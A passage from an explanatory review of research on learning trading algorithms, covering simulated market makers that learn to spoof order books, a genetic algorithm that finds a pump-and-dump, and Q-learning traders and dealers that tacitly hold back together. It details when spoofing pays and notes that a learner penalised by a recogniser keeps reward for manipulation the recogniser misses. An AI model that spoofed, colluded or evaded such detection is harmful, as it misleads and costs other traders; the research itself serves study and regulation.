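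The second possibility is a general weakness of training against a recogniser. The learner is penalised only for what the recogniser flags, so any profitable manipulation that it misses keeps its full reward. Byrd acknowledges that the guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the recogniser detects, and suggests using several recognisers together. Hiding a guided learner's bids from the fast traders would be a more direct check. If its profit then collapsed, the bids had probably been making money by misleading those traders.

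### A market maker's reasons to spoof

Byrd's result comes from particular learners in one simulator. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), ask more generally when a market maker's best strategy includes spoofing. When it does, any algorithm that learns well enough to find that strategy will spoof, however it was trained.

Their market maker observes two things, her inventory and the tilt of the order book. The tilt depends on the number of shares wanted at the best bid and on offer at the best ask:

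tilt = (shares bid − shares offered) / (shares bid + shares offered)

The book counts as buy-heavy if the tilt is above 1/3, sell-heavy if it is below −1/3, and neutral otherwise. With 600 shares bid and 200 offered, the tilt is 0.5, so the book is buy-heavy.

At each step the market maker can place a limit order for one unit, place a large limit order, trade one unit immediately, or do nothing. Any limit order that has not filled by the next step disappears. Her reward is:

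reward = change in wealth − λ × inventory²

λ measures how much she dislikes holding inventory, whether she owns shares or owes them. Because the formula squares the inventory, the penalty for holding three units is nine times the penalty for holding one. She therefore wants to return to zero, preferably through limit orders, which earn half the spread, rather than immediate trades, which cost half the spread.

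Cartea and colleagues count it as spoofing when the market maker places a large order on one side of the book and, at the next step, a limit order on the other side. They describe the individual actions as innocuous, but the large order seems less innocuous than that. The model assumes that at most one unit of it can fill, so it has the same immediate payoff and effect on inventory as a small order and differs only in tilting the book. The designer has not asked for spoofing, but has included an action whose only added use is to change what other traders see. Cancellation is also built into the action, so the algorithm never decides to cancel. This makes the model a less pure case of emergence than Byrd's learner, which had to combine separate actions for placing and cancelling.

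### The conditions for spoofing

The main result depends on how likely limit orders are to fill. Let S be the probability that a one-unit sell order fills before the next step, and B the same probability for a buy order. The theorem assumes that sell orders fill most often in a buy-heavy book and least often in a sell-heavy one, and that buy orders do the reverse:

S(sell-heavy) < S(neutral) < S(buy-heavy)

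B(buy-heavy) < B(neutral) < B(sell-heavy)

It then adds two conditions:

B(buy-heavy) < S(buy-heavy)

S(sell-heavy) < B(sell-heavy)

Selling with a limit order must be easier than buying with one when the book is buy-heavy, and harder when it is sell-heavy. If all these conditions hold and a large order reliably tilts the book, the best strategy includes spoofing for a range of values of λ. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so spoofing may also be optimal in markets that don't meet them.

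Cartea and colleagues estimated the probabilities from Nasdaq data for April 2023. They added imaginary one-unit orders to the back of the queue in the recorded order book and checked whether each would have filled. For Cisco shares, over five seconds, the results were:

| | Sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell order fills | 6.7% | 10.1% | 17.7% |
| Buy order fills | 18.5% | 10.3% | 7.1% |

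Suppose a market maker owns one unit too many and the book is sell-heavy. If she offers the unit honestly for two periods and the book stays that way, she has about a 13 per cent chance of selling. If she instead places a large bid in the first period, the book becomes buy-heavy, and she has a 17.7 per cent chance of selling in the second. But the large bid has an 18.5 per cent chance of filling, which would leave her with two units instead of one. A market maker with a high λ will not accept that risk, but one who minds inventory less may.

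The two conditions held for all six stocks that the researchers examined (Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Intel, Microsoft and Tesla), whether the market maker acted every five seconds, every second or every half second. The data show that orders fill at different rates depending on how the book is tilted. The spoofing is a prediction of the model, and nobody observed an algorithm doing it on Nasdaq.

The weakest assumption is probably that a fake tilt works like a real one. A book may become buy-heavy because good news has arrived, and the same news brings in buyers who fill the sell orders. A spoof order changes the book without any news, so it might attract fewer buyers than the recorded data suggest. Cartea and colleagues relax part of the assumption by letting a large order fail to tilt the book some of the time. The highest failure rate at which their conditions still hold is between 20 and 50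 per cent for most of the stocks, but only 4 to 20 per cent for Cisco and Intel, depending on how often the market maker acts. Even in this version, a tilt that the spoofer creates has the same effect on other traders as one that arises naturally.

Oddly, their analysis also found that a market maker sometimes prefers her large order to fill, because she then earns part of the spread and the tilted book helps her sell the extra unit quickly. In the situation the researchers plotted for Amazon, spoofing was optimal only when she had this preference. For Cisco, it was optimal in some cases where she had it and in some where she did not.

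It is doubtful whether the Amazon case should be called spoofing, because a spoofer is usually understood to be someone who does not want the trade. In the thesis *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges*, García Arenas (2025) develops the same model but calls the general pattern "manipulation" and keeps "spoofing" for cases where the market maker prefers the order not to fill. García Arenas also allows more than one unit of the large order to fill and finds that manipulation can still arise.

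### Two learning market makers

Cartea and colleagues also put two learning market makers into the same order book. Each could see the tilt but not the other's inventory, and large orders on opposite sides of the book offset each other. The researchers first trained each program as if it were alone, then let both keep learning as they traded together.

In one test with Cisco data, one program started with four units too many and the other with four too few, and both acted every second. Before learning together, they averaged about 21 and 19 completed spoofing sequences in 50 steps. Afterwards, the program set to avoid inventory more strongly had stopped spoofing, and the other completed about 11 sequences. Cartea and colleagues interpret this as coordination, in which one program leaves the spoofing to the other so that their large orders do not clash. When both programs started with no inventory,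 both kept spoofing, and the researchers think each took advantage of the tilts the other created.

The evidence for coordination is uneven. In the Cisco test, the share of large orders that clashed fell from 4.6 per cent to zero once the programs had learned together. In the same test with Amazon data, the share rose from almost zero to 2.3 per cent. The researchers report how often the programs spoofed and clashed, but not how much they earned. The tests therefore show that learners can adapt to each other's spoofing, but not that this amounts to tacit collusion.

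### Manipulation without cancelled orders

In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) tested a program that started with no strategy. The program was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of a large population of candidate solutions, then combines and randomly alters them to produce new ones. Each candidate was a list of 800 actions, each of which was to buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. Mizuta tested 10,000 lists at a time in a simulated market with 900 other traders, judged them only by profit, and repeated this for 1,500 generations, or 15 million simulations in all.

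The winning list began with heavy buying, which raised the price. Traders who follow trends then pushed it up further, and the program sold its shares at the higher price. This resembled a "pump and dump", in which someone inflates a price to sell at the top. It was not spoofing, because the program could only trade immediately and so had no waiting orders to cancel.

Mizuta then trained the program again with prices fixed in advance, so its trades could not affect them. Firms usually test strategies on historical data this way, which is called backtesting. The program no longer manipulated the market and mostly bought shares that were cheap relative to their underlying value.

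Mizuta ran the learning process only once, and every candidate faced the same traders making the same random choices. The winning list is therefore the solution to one simulated day, and nobody could use it on another. Mizuta replies that a single case is enough to show that unintended manipulation is possible. That is fair, but the simulated traders were easy to lead, because the weight they gave to recent price trends ranged up to 100, while the weight they gave to underlying value went no higher than 1.

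*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, from July 2026, also credits Mizuta's algorithm, but not the program of Martínez-Miranda and colleagues, with discovering its manipulation. The paper's own learner made profitable round trips, but it is weaker evidence of discovery than it first appears. The reward at each step was the price multiplied by the quantity bought, minus a cost, so the program was rewarded for buying even though a purchase uses up cash. It also had to finish with no shares. Together, these two rules account for much of the pattern it learned. When the researchers reversed the sign in the reward, the program sold first instead.

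The study also found that the learned strategy made no statistically significant profit when volatility was set to a level taken from real Microsoft share prices. It made a significant profit only when volatility was less than a fifth of that level. This limit probably applies more widely, since the effect of a program's own trades may be too small to exploit reliably in a noisy market.

### Why profit rewards misleading orders, and when it should not

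A displayed order can raise a trader's profit without ever leading to a trade. Let G be what she gains on her real trade because other people reacted to the displayed order. Let f be the probability that somebody trades against the displayed order, L her loss if they do, and c the cost of entering and cancelling it. If she makes the gain only when the displayed order does not fill, then:

expected profit = (1 − f) × G − f × L − c

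The spoofer in the small order book at the beginning wanted to sell 300 shares. She gains $10 by selling them at $10.02 instead of to the standing bidders. Suppose that if somebody fills her bid for 5,000 shares, she has to resell them for two cents less and loses $100. If cancelling is free, spoofing pays on average as long as the chance of her bid being filled is below about 9 per cent. If entering and cancelling the order costs $5, the limit falls to about 4.5 per cent, and if it costs $10, spoofing never pays.

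Q-learning can attribute a good sale to the large bid that came before it, just as it attributed the later payout to the fund's purchase before the close. The bid works because it misleads other traders, but the program only has to learn that placing the bid leads to a better sale.

Spoofing should fail when G is close to zero, which happens if nobody reacts to displayed orders. Byrd's spoofers could mislead only ten of more than a thousand traders. How strongly prices react can also depend on the order itself. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) train a network to predict price movements on cryptocurrency exchanges from the size of new limit orders and their distance from the best price.

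Spoofing should also fail when an unwanted trade is too costly. Cartea and colleagues prove that their market maker will not spoof if her dislike of inventory exceeds a certain ceiling. The ceiling is proportional to the spread, so the range of market makers who would spoof shrinks as the spread narrows. When the spread is close to zero, she can sell unwanted shares immediately at almost no cost and has no reason to trick anyone into buying them.

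Fines can also make spoofing unprofitable, as they did for the deliberately built manipulators, but a learner responds to a fine only if its reward includes it. Unlike a human trader, who can read about a prosecution and stop, a program trained in a simulator without a regulator never encounters a penalty. The designer could add one, but would then need a way to detect spoofing during training, and the penalty would be only as accurate as that detection.

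A learner cannot discover the effect of its orders if its training leaves that effect out. Mizuta's comparison suggests that ordinary backtesting is fairly safe for this reason. But training on historical data can include the effect. Cartea and colleagues trained their market makers without any live trading, using probabilities from recorded Nasdaq data, and the programs still learned to spoof because the model let a large order tilt the order book. This risk comes with a more realistic simulator, which many firms would want because a program trained without such effects will misjudge what its trades cost.

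## Informed traders that learn to hold back together

Dou and colleagues measured whether rival trading programs that learn side by side earn more than competition should allow. Each program receives information about an asset's true value before the rest of the market does, and learns how aggressively to trade on it. The method comes from Calvano and colleagues, who found in 2020 that rival sellers' pricing programs can learn to keep prices high. The trading study is a July 2025 working paper that the American Economic Review has asked Dou and colleagues to revise and resubmit.

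### The market

In each period, the traders trade a new asset, such as an option about to expire, which pays out its true value when the period ends. The informed traders know this value exactly. Noise traders, who don't know it, buy or sell random amounts for unrelated reasons, such as a need for cash.

Another group of investors ignores short-term news and compares the price only with the asset's average value, buying when the price is lower and selling when it is higher. Dou and colleagues have in mind pension funds that hedge their risks and small investors who trade on chart patterns.

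A market maker sets the price and takes the other side of whatever is left over. She sees the total of the informed and noise traders' orders, but not who placed which. She wants to hold little inventory, and she also wants a price close to the true value, which she tries to infer from the total. Her price follows a simple rule:

price = average value + price impact × (informed orders + noise orders)

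An informed trader who knows that the asset is cheap wants to buy it. But each unit that she or a rival buys raises the price and reduces the profit on her other units.

### Competing, holding back and cheating

Suppose the asset is worth 100 on average, and two informed traders know that today it is worth 101. The price impact is 1, so each unit bought raises the price by 1, and the noise traders happen to stay out. If one trader buys x units and the other buys y, the first earns:

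profit = x × (1 − x − y)

If the rival buys y, a trader does best by buying (1 − y) / 2. Both traders do this only when each buys 1/3 of a unit. The price then rises to 100.67, and each trader earns 1/3 per unit on 1/3 of a unit, or 0.111.

A cartel would buy 1/2 in total, the amount that maximizes the two traders' combined profit. Each would buy 1/4 at a price of 100.50 and earn 0.125. But a trader who expects her partner to buy only 1/4 can earn more by buying 3/8, which lowers the partner's profit.

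| | Purchases | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 1/3 and 1/3 | 100.67 | 0.111 and 0.111 |
| Cartel | 1/4 and 1/4 | 100.50 | 0.125 and 0.125 |
| One cheats on the cartel | 3/8 and 1/4 | 100.63 | 0.141 and 0.094 |

Dou and colleagues place the programs' results between competition and a cartel with an index:

collusion index = (profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

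The index is 0 for competitors and 1 for a perfect cartel. If each trader in the example buys 0.3 units, each earns 0.120, and the index is (0.120 − 0.111) / (0.125 − 0.111), or 0.64. With two traders, even a perfect cartel earns only 12.5 per cent more than competitors, so a high index can mean only a modest increase in profit.

### A thousand sessions

The experiments replace the informed traders with Q-learning programs, usually two, and reward each for its own trading profit. Each program's inputs are the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but not the other program's orders. With ten possible values, 31 price levels and fifteen order sizes, each program's Q-table has 46,500 entries.

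Each experiment consists of 1,000 separate sessions. A session counts as finished only when neither program has changed its preferred order in any situation for a million periods in a row. Sessions took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to finish, depending on the experiment.

Dou and colleagues then varied the typical size of the noise traders' orders, from less than 0.01 units to about 150. In a market with many investors who ignore news, the index averaged about 0.75 when noise orders were around 0.1 units, which meant profits about 10 per cent above the competitive level. The index fell as noise increased, reached its lowest point somewhere between 3 and 20 units, and then rose again. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes the programs as colluding when noise is low and when it is high "but not in the middle". The 2025 paper goes further and treats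 profits as above the competitive level throughout.

The level of the index is weaker evidence than it looks because the programs can choose only order sizes from slightly below the cartel's amount to slightly above the competitive amount (about 0.24 to 0.34 units in the worked example). Two programs that always chose the middle size would score 0.75, and two that chose at random would average about 0.68. If the sizes had ranged from zero to twice the competitive amount, random choice would have scored far below zero. Better evidence comes from how the index changes when the researchers change the market, and how the programs respond when something disturbs them.

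### Holding back under threat of punishment

When noise is low and many investors ignore news, the traders in nearly all sessions end up using what economists call a price-trigger strategy, which theorists worked out in the 1980s for rivals who cannot watch each other directly. Everyone holds back as long as the price moves moderately. If it moves too far, somebody has probably cheated, so everyone trades aggressively for a while.

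In the worked example, a trader who sees the price reach 100.63 when it should have reached 100.50 can tell that her partner bought too much. The partner gains 0.016 by cheating. If both then go back to buying 1/3, each earns 0.014 less per period than by holding back, so it takes two periods to wipe out the partner's gain.

The programs cannot reason in this way, so they have to arrive at the strategy by trial and error. Dou and colleagues explain it as follows:

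1. At first both programs choose mostly at random, and large orders do well against a rival like that. If the rival buys 0.29 units on average, buying 1/3 earns 0.125 and buying 1/4 earns only 0.115.
2. As random choices become rarer, both programs place large orders, and each now earns 0.111. The estimates for large orders sink in every situation.
3. In situations that follow a moderate price move, the estimate for a large order eventually sinks below the estimate for a small one. Both programs switch to small orders there and earn more. Their small orders also produce another moderate price move, so the same situation keeps coming back and the estimate for small orders keeps rising.
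4. In situations that follow a large price move, large orders still have the highest estimate. Both programs place them, and this works as a punishment although neither program has any notion of punishing.

To check that the finished programs behave this way, the researchers added an unexpected noise order that moved the price in the same direction as a cheat would have. A shock of 0.25 per cent of a typical informed order did not change what the programs did next. Shocks of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all set off similar amounts of aggressive trading in the next period, as a threshold would produce. The reaction continued into a further period, but much more weakly.

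The researchers also forced one program to trade too aggressively for a single period. That program profited at the other's expense, but in the next period both traded aggressively and did worse than usual.

In the most persuasive test, the programs could no longer see the previous price, and the index fell to zero. The list of order sizes had not changed, so the earlier result cannot have come from that list alone. At low noise, making the programs value future profits more raised the index, as expected if the prospect of later punishment holds them back.

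Dou and colleagues also plot the programs' reactions beside those of an ideal price-trigger strategy, and the two look very much alike. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the ideal strategy's settings to match the programs' average index, the length of their punishment and the size of one of their reactions.

It is also unclear how often a real market would be quiet enough for punishment to be the main mechanism. In these simulations, that held only up to noise orders of about 3 units. A typical informed order is a little over 100 units, so a noise order of 0.1 is roughly a thousandth of that. At such low noise levels, the informed traders deal almost entirely with each other, the market maker and the investors who ignore news.

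### Giving up on large orders after bad luck

When there is a lot of noise, the programs can infer little from the previous price about what the other did, so they stop reacting to it. When the researchers forced one program to trade aggressively, the other carried on as before, even though it had lost money. Yet the index was high again, which the researchers attribute to a learning bias they call over-pruning.

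In the worked example, a rival buys 0.3 units and noise traders either buy or sell 2 units. When the noise traders buy, they push the price up, to the learner's disadvantage.

| Learner's order | Noise traders buy | Noise traders sell | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −0.388 | 0.613 | 0.113 |
| 1/3 | −0.544 | 0.789 | 0.122 |

The larger order is better on average, but its results vary more. Suppose a run of bad luck pushes the learner's estimate for the large order below its estimate for the small one. The learner then stops placing large orders, so the estimate stays too low. A run of good luck makes the estimate too high, but the learner then keeps placing large orders, and ordinary results bring the estimate back down.

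Errors that make an action look too good therefore correct themselves, while errors that make it look too bad can last. Large orders are more prone to these lasting errors because their results vary more. Random exploration could correct the errors, but it is phased out during training. Both programs end up preferring small orders, and each benefits from the other's mistake.

Here too, the list of order sizes could explain part of the index, since a program that cannot tell the sizes apart might settle on any of them. But it probably does not explain all of it. In the noisiest market for which Dou and colleagues give profits, each program earned about 54.5. Competitive profits there should be roughly 49 and cartel profits roughly 55, so the index is about 0.9, well above what arbitrary choices would produce.

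Over-pruning also appeared at every noise level when few investors ignored news. In that case, the market maker concentrates on working out the true value from the orders she receives. Informed traders have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing that value, so the price reflects mostly noise.

| | Little noise trading | Much noise trading |
|---|---|---|
| Many investors ignore news | Price-trigger strategy | Over-pruning |
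| Few investors ignore news | Over-pruning | Over-pruning |

Adding competitors weakens both mechanisms. The index fell as the number of programs rose from two to nine, although at low noise it began to fall only from four onwards. In an interview for Wharton's *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein said that similar algorithms make collusion easier but are not necessary for it.

### Less accurate prices and the people who pay

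When informed traders hold back, prices reflect less of what they know. Dou and colleagues found that a higher index went with less accurate prices, whichever mechanism was at work. It also went with lower liquidity. By this they mean that an extra order from a noise trader changed the market maker's inventory by more.

The error in the price can grow by a larger percentage than the traders' profits. In the worked example, competing traders move the price two thirds of the way to the true value, which leaves an error of 0.33. At an index of 0.75, each trader buys about 0.29 units and the error is 0.42. Profits are then 9 per cent higher than under competition, and the error is 25 per cent higher.

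Who loses money depends on the market. With little noise and many investors who ignore news, each program earned about 54 a period, and those investors lost about 108 in total. With noise orders of around 100 units, the investors lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. In the noisiest market, the investors who ignore news gained about 16, and only the noise traders lost money.

Most of these losses would have occurred without collusion, because people who trade against someone with better information lose money anyway. They lose somewhat more when the programs hold back. If the programs' profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level, roughly 98 of the 108 would have gone to them even if they had competed fully.

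### Whether to call it collusion

Bloomberg Law's *Wharton Experiment Finds ‘Dumb’ AI Bots Collude to Rig Markets* (2025) reported that the programs "formed price-fixing cartels" and "chose to collude". Less than a week later, Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collude", arguing that it means having a secret agreement and suggests wrongdoing. Brown asks how the programs could have secret agreements when, according to the Wharton paper's own abstract, there was no agreement, communication or intent. By Brown's count, the paper uses some form of the word 322 times in 44 pages.

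This is a fair point about ordinary English and a good objection to the news story. A program that picks the highest number in a table has not chosen to collude in any sense a newspaper reader would recognise. It is a weaker objection to the study, because Dou and colleagues' definition of collusion does not require an agreement. Economists have long used "tacit collusion" this way. Replacing "collusion" with "joint restraint" throughout the paper would remove the apparent contradiction without changing any of the measurements.

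The title of Brown's column suggests a more substantial complaint, that traders hold back in any market. They do, and even the competitors in the worked example buy only 1/3 each, because buying more would worsen their own price. The index already accounts for this, since it starts from what competitors would earn and counts only the restraint beyond that.

The word "collusion" still matters, because antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and someone who hears the word may assume that the programs have broken the law. Goldstein argues that the legal test should change. Regulators look for communication or intent because they believe people can hardly sustain collusion without it, but that may not be true of programs. This argument supports changing the rule but does not bring the programs within the present one.

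### Whether a learning error counts

A narrower objection, which applies only to over-pruning, is that two programs that have each wrongly given up on large orders are not cooperating, however much they earn. Dou and colleagues accept that over-pruning "may not count as collusion" by the standards of Calvano and colleagues, but reply that it meets their own definition and does about as much damage to prices.

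That is reasonable for judging how well the market works, but the two mechanisms should differ in how long they survive once firms pay attention. Suppose both programs buy 1/4 because of over-pruning. Either firm could raise its profit from 0.125 to 0.139 by buying 1/3 in every period, and its rival would not react. With noise orders of around 100 units, noise moves the price by only about a fifth of the usual information gap, so a few hundred trial periods should be enough to discover this. Under a price-trigger strategy, a firm that ran the same trial would set off a round of aggressive trading and might conclude that larger orders do not raise profit.

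Research on pricing programs supports the view that this restraint depends on poor exploration. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin attribute seemingly collusive results to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) studies simple learners that have no memory of past prices. Two identical learners with no randomness in their choices always ended up with collusive prices, while two that kept exploring at a constant rate never did in the long run. The programs in the trading study fall between these cases because they explore heavily at first and eventually stop.

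The long run can take a very long time to arrive, however. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that high prices between Q-learners without memory must eventually collapse, but that continued exploration by both programs can delay this, because some exploratory moves restore the estimates that keep prices high. A firm might also never test larger orders, particularly if its program is making money and the test looks risky.

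Markets can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, as long as their mistakes are independent and cancel out. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that programs trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. Over-pruning leads to shared mistakes even when the programs have no data in common, because the learning method pushes each of them towards orders that are too small.

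Dou and colleagues warn that limiting what programs can remember, the obvious remedy for price-trigger strategies, could make over-pruning worse. Their own test did not show this at low noise, where hiding the previous price restored competition, so the danger is probably greatest in noisier markets.

### Whether the punishment deters

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) also challenges the evidence for price-trigger strategies, though indirectly. It revisits the original pricing experiment of Calvano and colleagues, using 1,024 trained pairs of Q-learning sellers. Prices again settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period, its rival also cut its price, and both prices usually returned to their earlier levels. Calvano and colleagues had interpreted this pattern as punishment.

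Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then switched learning off and examined the finished programs. When they forced a seller to raise its price, which helps its rival, prices fell in the same way in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. About nine in ten pairs would have returned to the same prices from any starting point, so their return after a price cut is not evidence of how they treat cheats.

They also calculated the most profitable way to exploit each finished program, assuming its strategy stayed fixed. This raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average, although a single price cut of the kind used in the original test usually lost money. On this account, the high prices last because neither program ever tries the more profitable strategy, and the threat of punishment would not stop a rival that did.

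Nobody has yet published the same examination of the trading programs, and the results for the pricing programs may not carry over. The trading programs ignored small price shocks and reacted to larger ones, which is closer to a real trigger than reacting to every disturbance. But the reported shocks all moved the price in the direction that a cheat would, so they don't show how the programs react to a shock in the opposite direction. Dou and colleagues checked whether a program could gain by changing its strategy and found that no local change was worth making, though they describe the result as only approximately an equilibrium. A search over all strategies, like the one for the pricing programs, would be a much harder test to pass.

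Hiding the previous price shows that the programs need to react to past prices to hold back together, but it still leaves open whether their reactions would make cheating unprofitable for a rival who looked for the best way to cheat.

### Simple programs that train together

Hao Yang, who discussed the work of Dou and colleagues at a workshop on AI in finance, asked whether traders really train their programs for so long, whether market conditions would stay the same in the meantime, and whether there would be enough data. These doubts have some force, because at one period per second, 20 million periods would take more than three years of trading days, and 50 billion would take more than 8,000 years. Each period in the model also covers the whole life of an option, which normally lasts much longer than a second.

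Dou and colleagues answer that firms train such programs in simulators, where long training runs can be completed quickly. Goldstein adds that experiments on programs avoid a familiar weakness of experiments on people, who may behave differently in a laboratory. This is true, but a program may behave exactly as it did in the simulator and still meet a market that works differently.

One especially important difference is that the two programs in the experiments learn together for millions of periods, whereas a hedge fund that trains a program in its own simulator does not have its rival's program to train against. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested this for pricing by pairing finished programs that had trained with different partners. An index of the same kind as the trading one fell from 0.67 to 0.13. They conclude that what each program had learned worked only with the partner it had trained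 with. When Calvano and colleagues gave their sellers new partners and let them keep learning, coordination partly recovered, but only after tens of thousands more periods.

The same is likely true of price-trigger strategies in trading, since both programs have to treat the same price moves as a sign of cheating. Over-pruning should carry over much better, because a program that has learned in one noisy market to avoid large orders will avoid them against any rival, at least until it starts exploring again. If so, separately trained programs are least likely to bring to a real market the kind of restraint that looks most like a cartel.

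Mixing different kinds of program may prevent lasting collusion. In the pricing game in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two programs built on the same language model reached lasting collusion after about 195 rounds on average, but one of them paired with a Q-learning program did not.

Q-learning with a table is also among the simplest forms of reinforcement learning, and a firm with money at stake would probably use something more powerful. Dou and colleagues regard the bias behind over-pruning as a general feature of learning from reward, and found that giving their programs a longer memory strengthened price-trigger collusion. They have since extended the work to programs that plan ahead. *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (2026) comes closest to an independent replication in trading. It reports collusive behaviour among programs that learn with neural networks, so collusive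 results are not confined to simple tables. However, those programs work on a different problem, optimal execution, in which the aim is to complete a large order at a good price rather than to profit from private information about an asset's value.

However, more powerful programs can behave less like the traders of economic theory. *ABIDES-MARL* (2025) trained one informed trader and several market makers in a related market. When the researchers restricted the programs to simple linear strategies, prices gradually came to reflect the trader's information, as theory predicts. With a more flexible neural network, the informed trader drove prices towards the lowest level the simulator allowed, whatever the starting conditions. The study did not test collusion, because it had only one informed trader, but it suggests that results from one learning method are an unreliable guide to results from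 another.

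## Learning market makers and traders that plan ahead

The informed traders in the study by Dou and colleagues held back by placing small orders. Market makers can also hold back by quoting worse prices to everyone who trades with them. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets* (Colliard, Foucault and Lovo, 2025), market makers chose their quotes by Q-learning. The quotes settled well above the competitive level, although the programs had no memory of past prices and so could not follow a strategy of punishing each other.

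### Two dealers and a million clients

In each round, a client asks two dealers for a price to buy one share. The share pays 4 or 0 with equal probability, so it is worth 2 on average. The client values it at its payoff plus a random personal amount, typically about 5 in either direction. She buys from the dealer with the lower quote if that quote is no higher than her valuation. If the quotes are equal, the dealers split the sale. Each dealer's program then learns only its own profit.

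Clients are more likely to buy when the share is going to pay 4, so a dealer who charged 2 would lose money. Economists call this problem adverse selection. In Glosten and Milgrom's standard 1985 model, competition should push the price down until dealers just break even, which here is at 2.68. Because the programs can quote only in steps of 0.1, rational competitors might stop at 2.8.

Each program chooses among 139 prices, from 1.1 to 14.9, and keeps a profit estimate for each. Colliard and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions of a million clients each. In every session, both programs ended up preferring the same price, which was above the competitive one and averaged 4.97 across sessions.

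At a price of 5, about 29 per cent of clients buy, compared with 44 per cent at 2.8. Those shares turn out to be worth about 2.90 on average, so the dealers earn about 2.10 on each sale. A monopolist facing the same clients would charge about 6.50 and earn 0.70 per client. The two dealers together earn 0.61 per client, which would score about 0.87 on the collusion index that Dou and colleagues use for informed traders.

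### Why the dealers do not undercut each other

When both dealers charge 5, each earns 0.30 per client. A dealer who cut her price to 4.90 would earn 0.59 per client, because she would make every sale. The programs fail to learn this because results vary so much from client to client. At 4.90, about 70 per cent of clients buy nothing, 21 per cent buy a share that pays 4, which earns the dealer 0.90, and 8 per cent buy a worthless share, which earns her 4.90. A short run of bad luck can easily make 4.90 look worse than 5.

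The programs also stop experimenting too early. Each makes about 12,500 random choices in a session, or roughly 90 for each price, and most come near the start. Prices fall over about the first 20,000 clients and then settle. By then only about 18 random tries per price remain, and each moves the estimate for that price just 1 per cent of the way towards the latest result.

Colliard and colleagues note that this is much like the over-pruning of the informed traders. They say their own result is not tacit collusion, because programs without memory cannot reward or punish a rival, but it would still meet the broader definition that Dou and colleagues use. Limiting memory would have no effect here, since the programs already have none, but prices moved closer to the competitive level when experimentation faded more slowly.

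Colliard and colleagues found that when firms choose their programs' experimentation settings themselves, they do not keep increasing experimentation to outdo each other. Trying random prices costs money. Longer experimentation also helps a firm only for a while, because the rival's program eventually lowers its price too and both firms end up worse off. The rival's program can react without any memory of past prices because it is still updating its estimates. If it sells nothing at 5, its estimate for that price falls from 0.30 to below 0.25 after 19 clients, and another price may then look better.

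High prices can therefore survive even when designers choose the settings carefully, which complicates the claim that nobody intended those prices. A firm may limit experimentation for the ordinary commercial reason that random quotes lose money. But a firm that limits it because it knows more experimentation would start a price war comes closer to intending the high prices, though it still has made no agreement with its rival.

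### More dealers and better-informed clients

In the standard theory, two dealers are enough for full competition, so adding a third changes nothing. The learning dealers' prices, however, fell towards the competitive level as more of them entered. If five dealers share the sales at a price of 5, each earns 0.12 per client, but one who undercuts the others earns 0.59. The gain from undercutting is larger than with two dealers, so a program is more likely to detect it. Colliard and colleagues mention that Brogaard and Garriott found a similar effect when high-frequency market makers entered the market for Canadian shares.

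To isolate the effect of better-informed clients, the researchers built a second market in which clients were just as likely to buy at any given price, but their valuations were unrelated to the share's payoff. As expected, quotes were higher in the market with informed clients, because dealers had to cover their losses to those clients. But the dealers' profit per sale was lower. Informed clients seldom buy shares that turn out to be worthless, which are the dealers' most profitable sales. Without those occasional large profits, results vary less and the programs learn more easily.

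Dealers also charged more when clients' personal valuations varied more. Theory predicts the opposite, because a purchase then reveals less about the payoff, so dealers need less protection. A regulator who saw spreads widen in such a market might suspect an agreement, even though the dealers' programs were only learning from noisier results.

The finished programs also responded unevenly to changes in risk. When the share's payoff became more volatile, their profits fell, so they lowered their estimates of what the current price would earn and soon switched to a higher price. When the payoff became less volatile, their profits rose, so the current price still looked best and they kept it. Each program was only comparing its own estimates, but quotes that rise quickly and don't come back down may look like the work of a cartel.

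### The minimum price step

Exchanges set a minimum step between prices, called the tick size. Cartea, Chang and Penalva (2022), in *Algorithmic Collusion in Electronic Markets*, find that learning market makers tacitly collude and that a large tick size hinders competition. A smaller tick size lowers the cost of trading, but the market makers take longer to settle.

Simple arithmetic shows one way a large step can protect profits. Suppose two dealers charge the same price, m cents above their cost, and share the sales equally. Each earns m / 2 per client on average. If one of them undercuts by a single step of t cents and takes every sale, she earns m − t. Ignoring any extra sales at the lower price, undercutting pays only if:

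m > 2 × t

With a step of five cents, a margin of up to ten cents can therefore last even between dealers who understand the market perfectly, and the limit falls to two cents with a step of one cent. A margin that lasts only for this reason would not be collusion as Dou and colleagues define it, because neither dealer could gain by cutting her price.

Human market makers have been suspected of making the step larger. In 1994, when share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, Christie and Schultz reported that market makers were avoiding the odd eighths, which doubled the effective step to 25 cents. Many people took the finding as evidence of tacit collusion, and it helped bring about the change to decimal prices.

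Colliard and colleagues found that a smaller price step can also widen spreads, which seems to contradict the result on trading costs. The difference probably comes from how long the programs learn. A smaller step gives the programs more prices to test, so they test each one less often. Colliard and colleagues' programs gradually stop experimenting, and slower learning leaves them stuck at higher prices. Cartea, Chang and Penalva instead analyse long-run behaviour, and prove that in a symmetric repeated game between two players, many learning algorithms converge to equilibria of the single-round game. An exchange that reduces its price step therefore cannot count on narrower spreads if the programs trading there have largely stopped learning.

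### Speculators that create a bubble together

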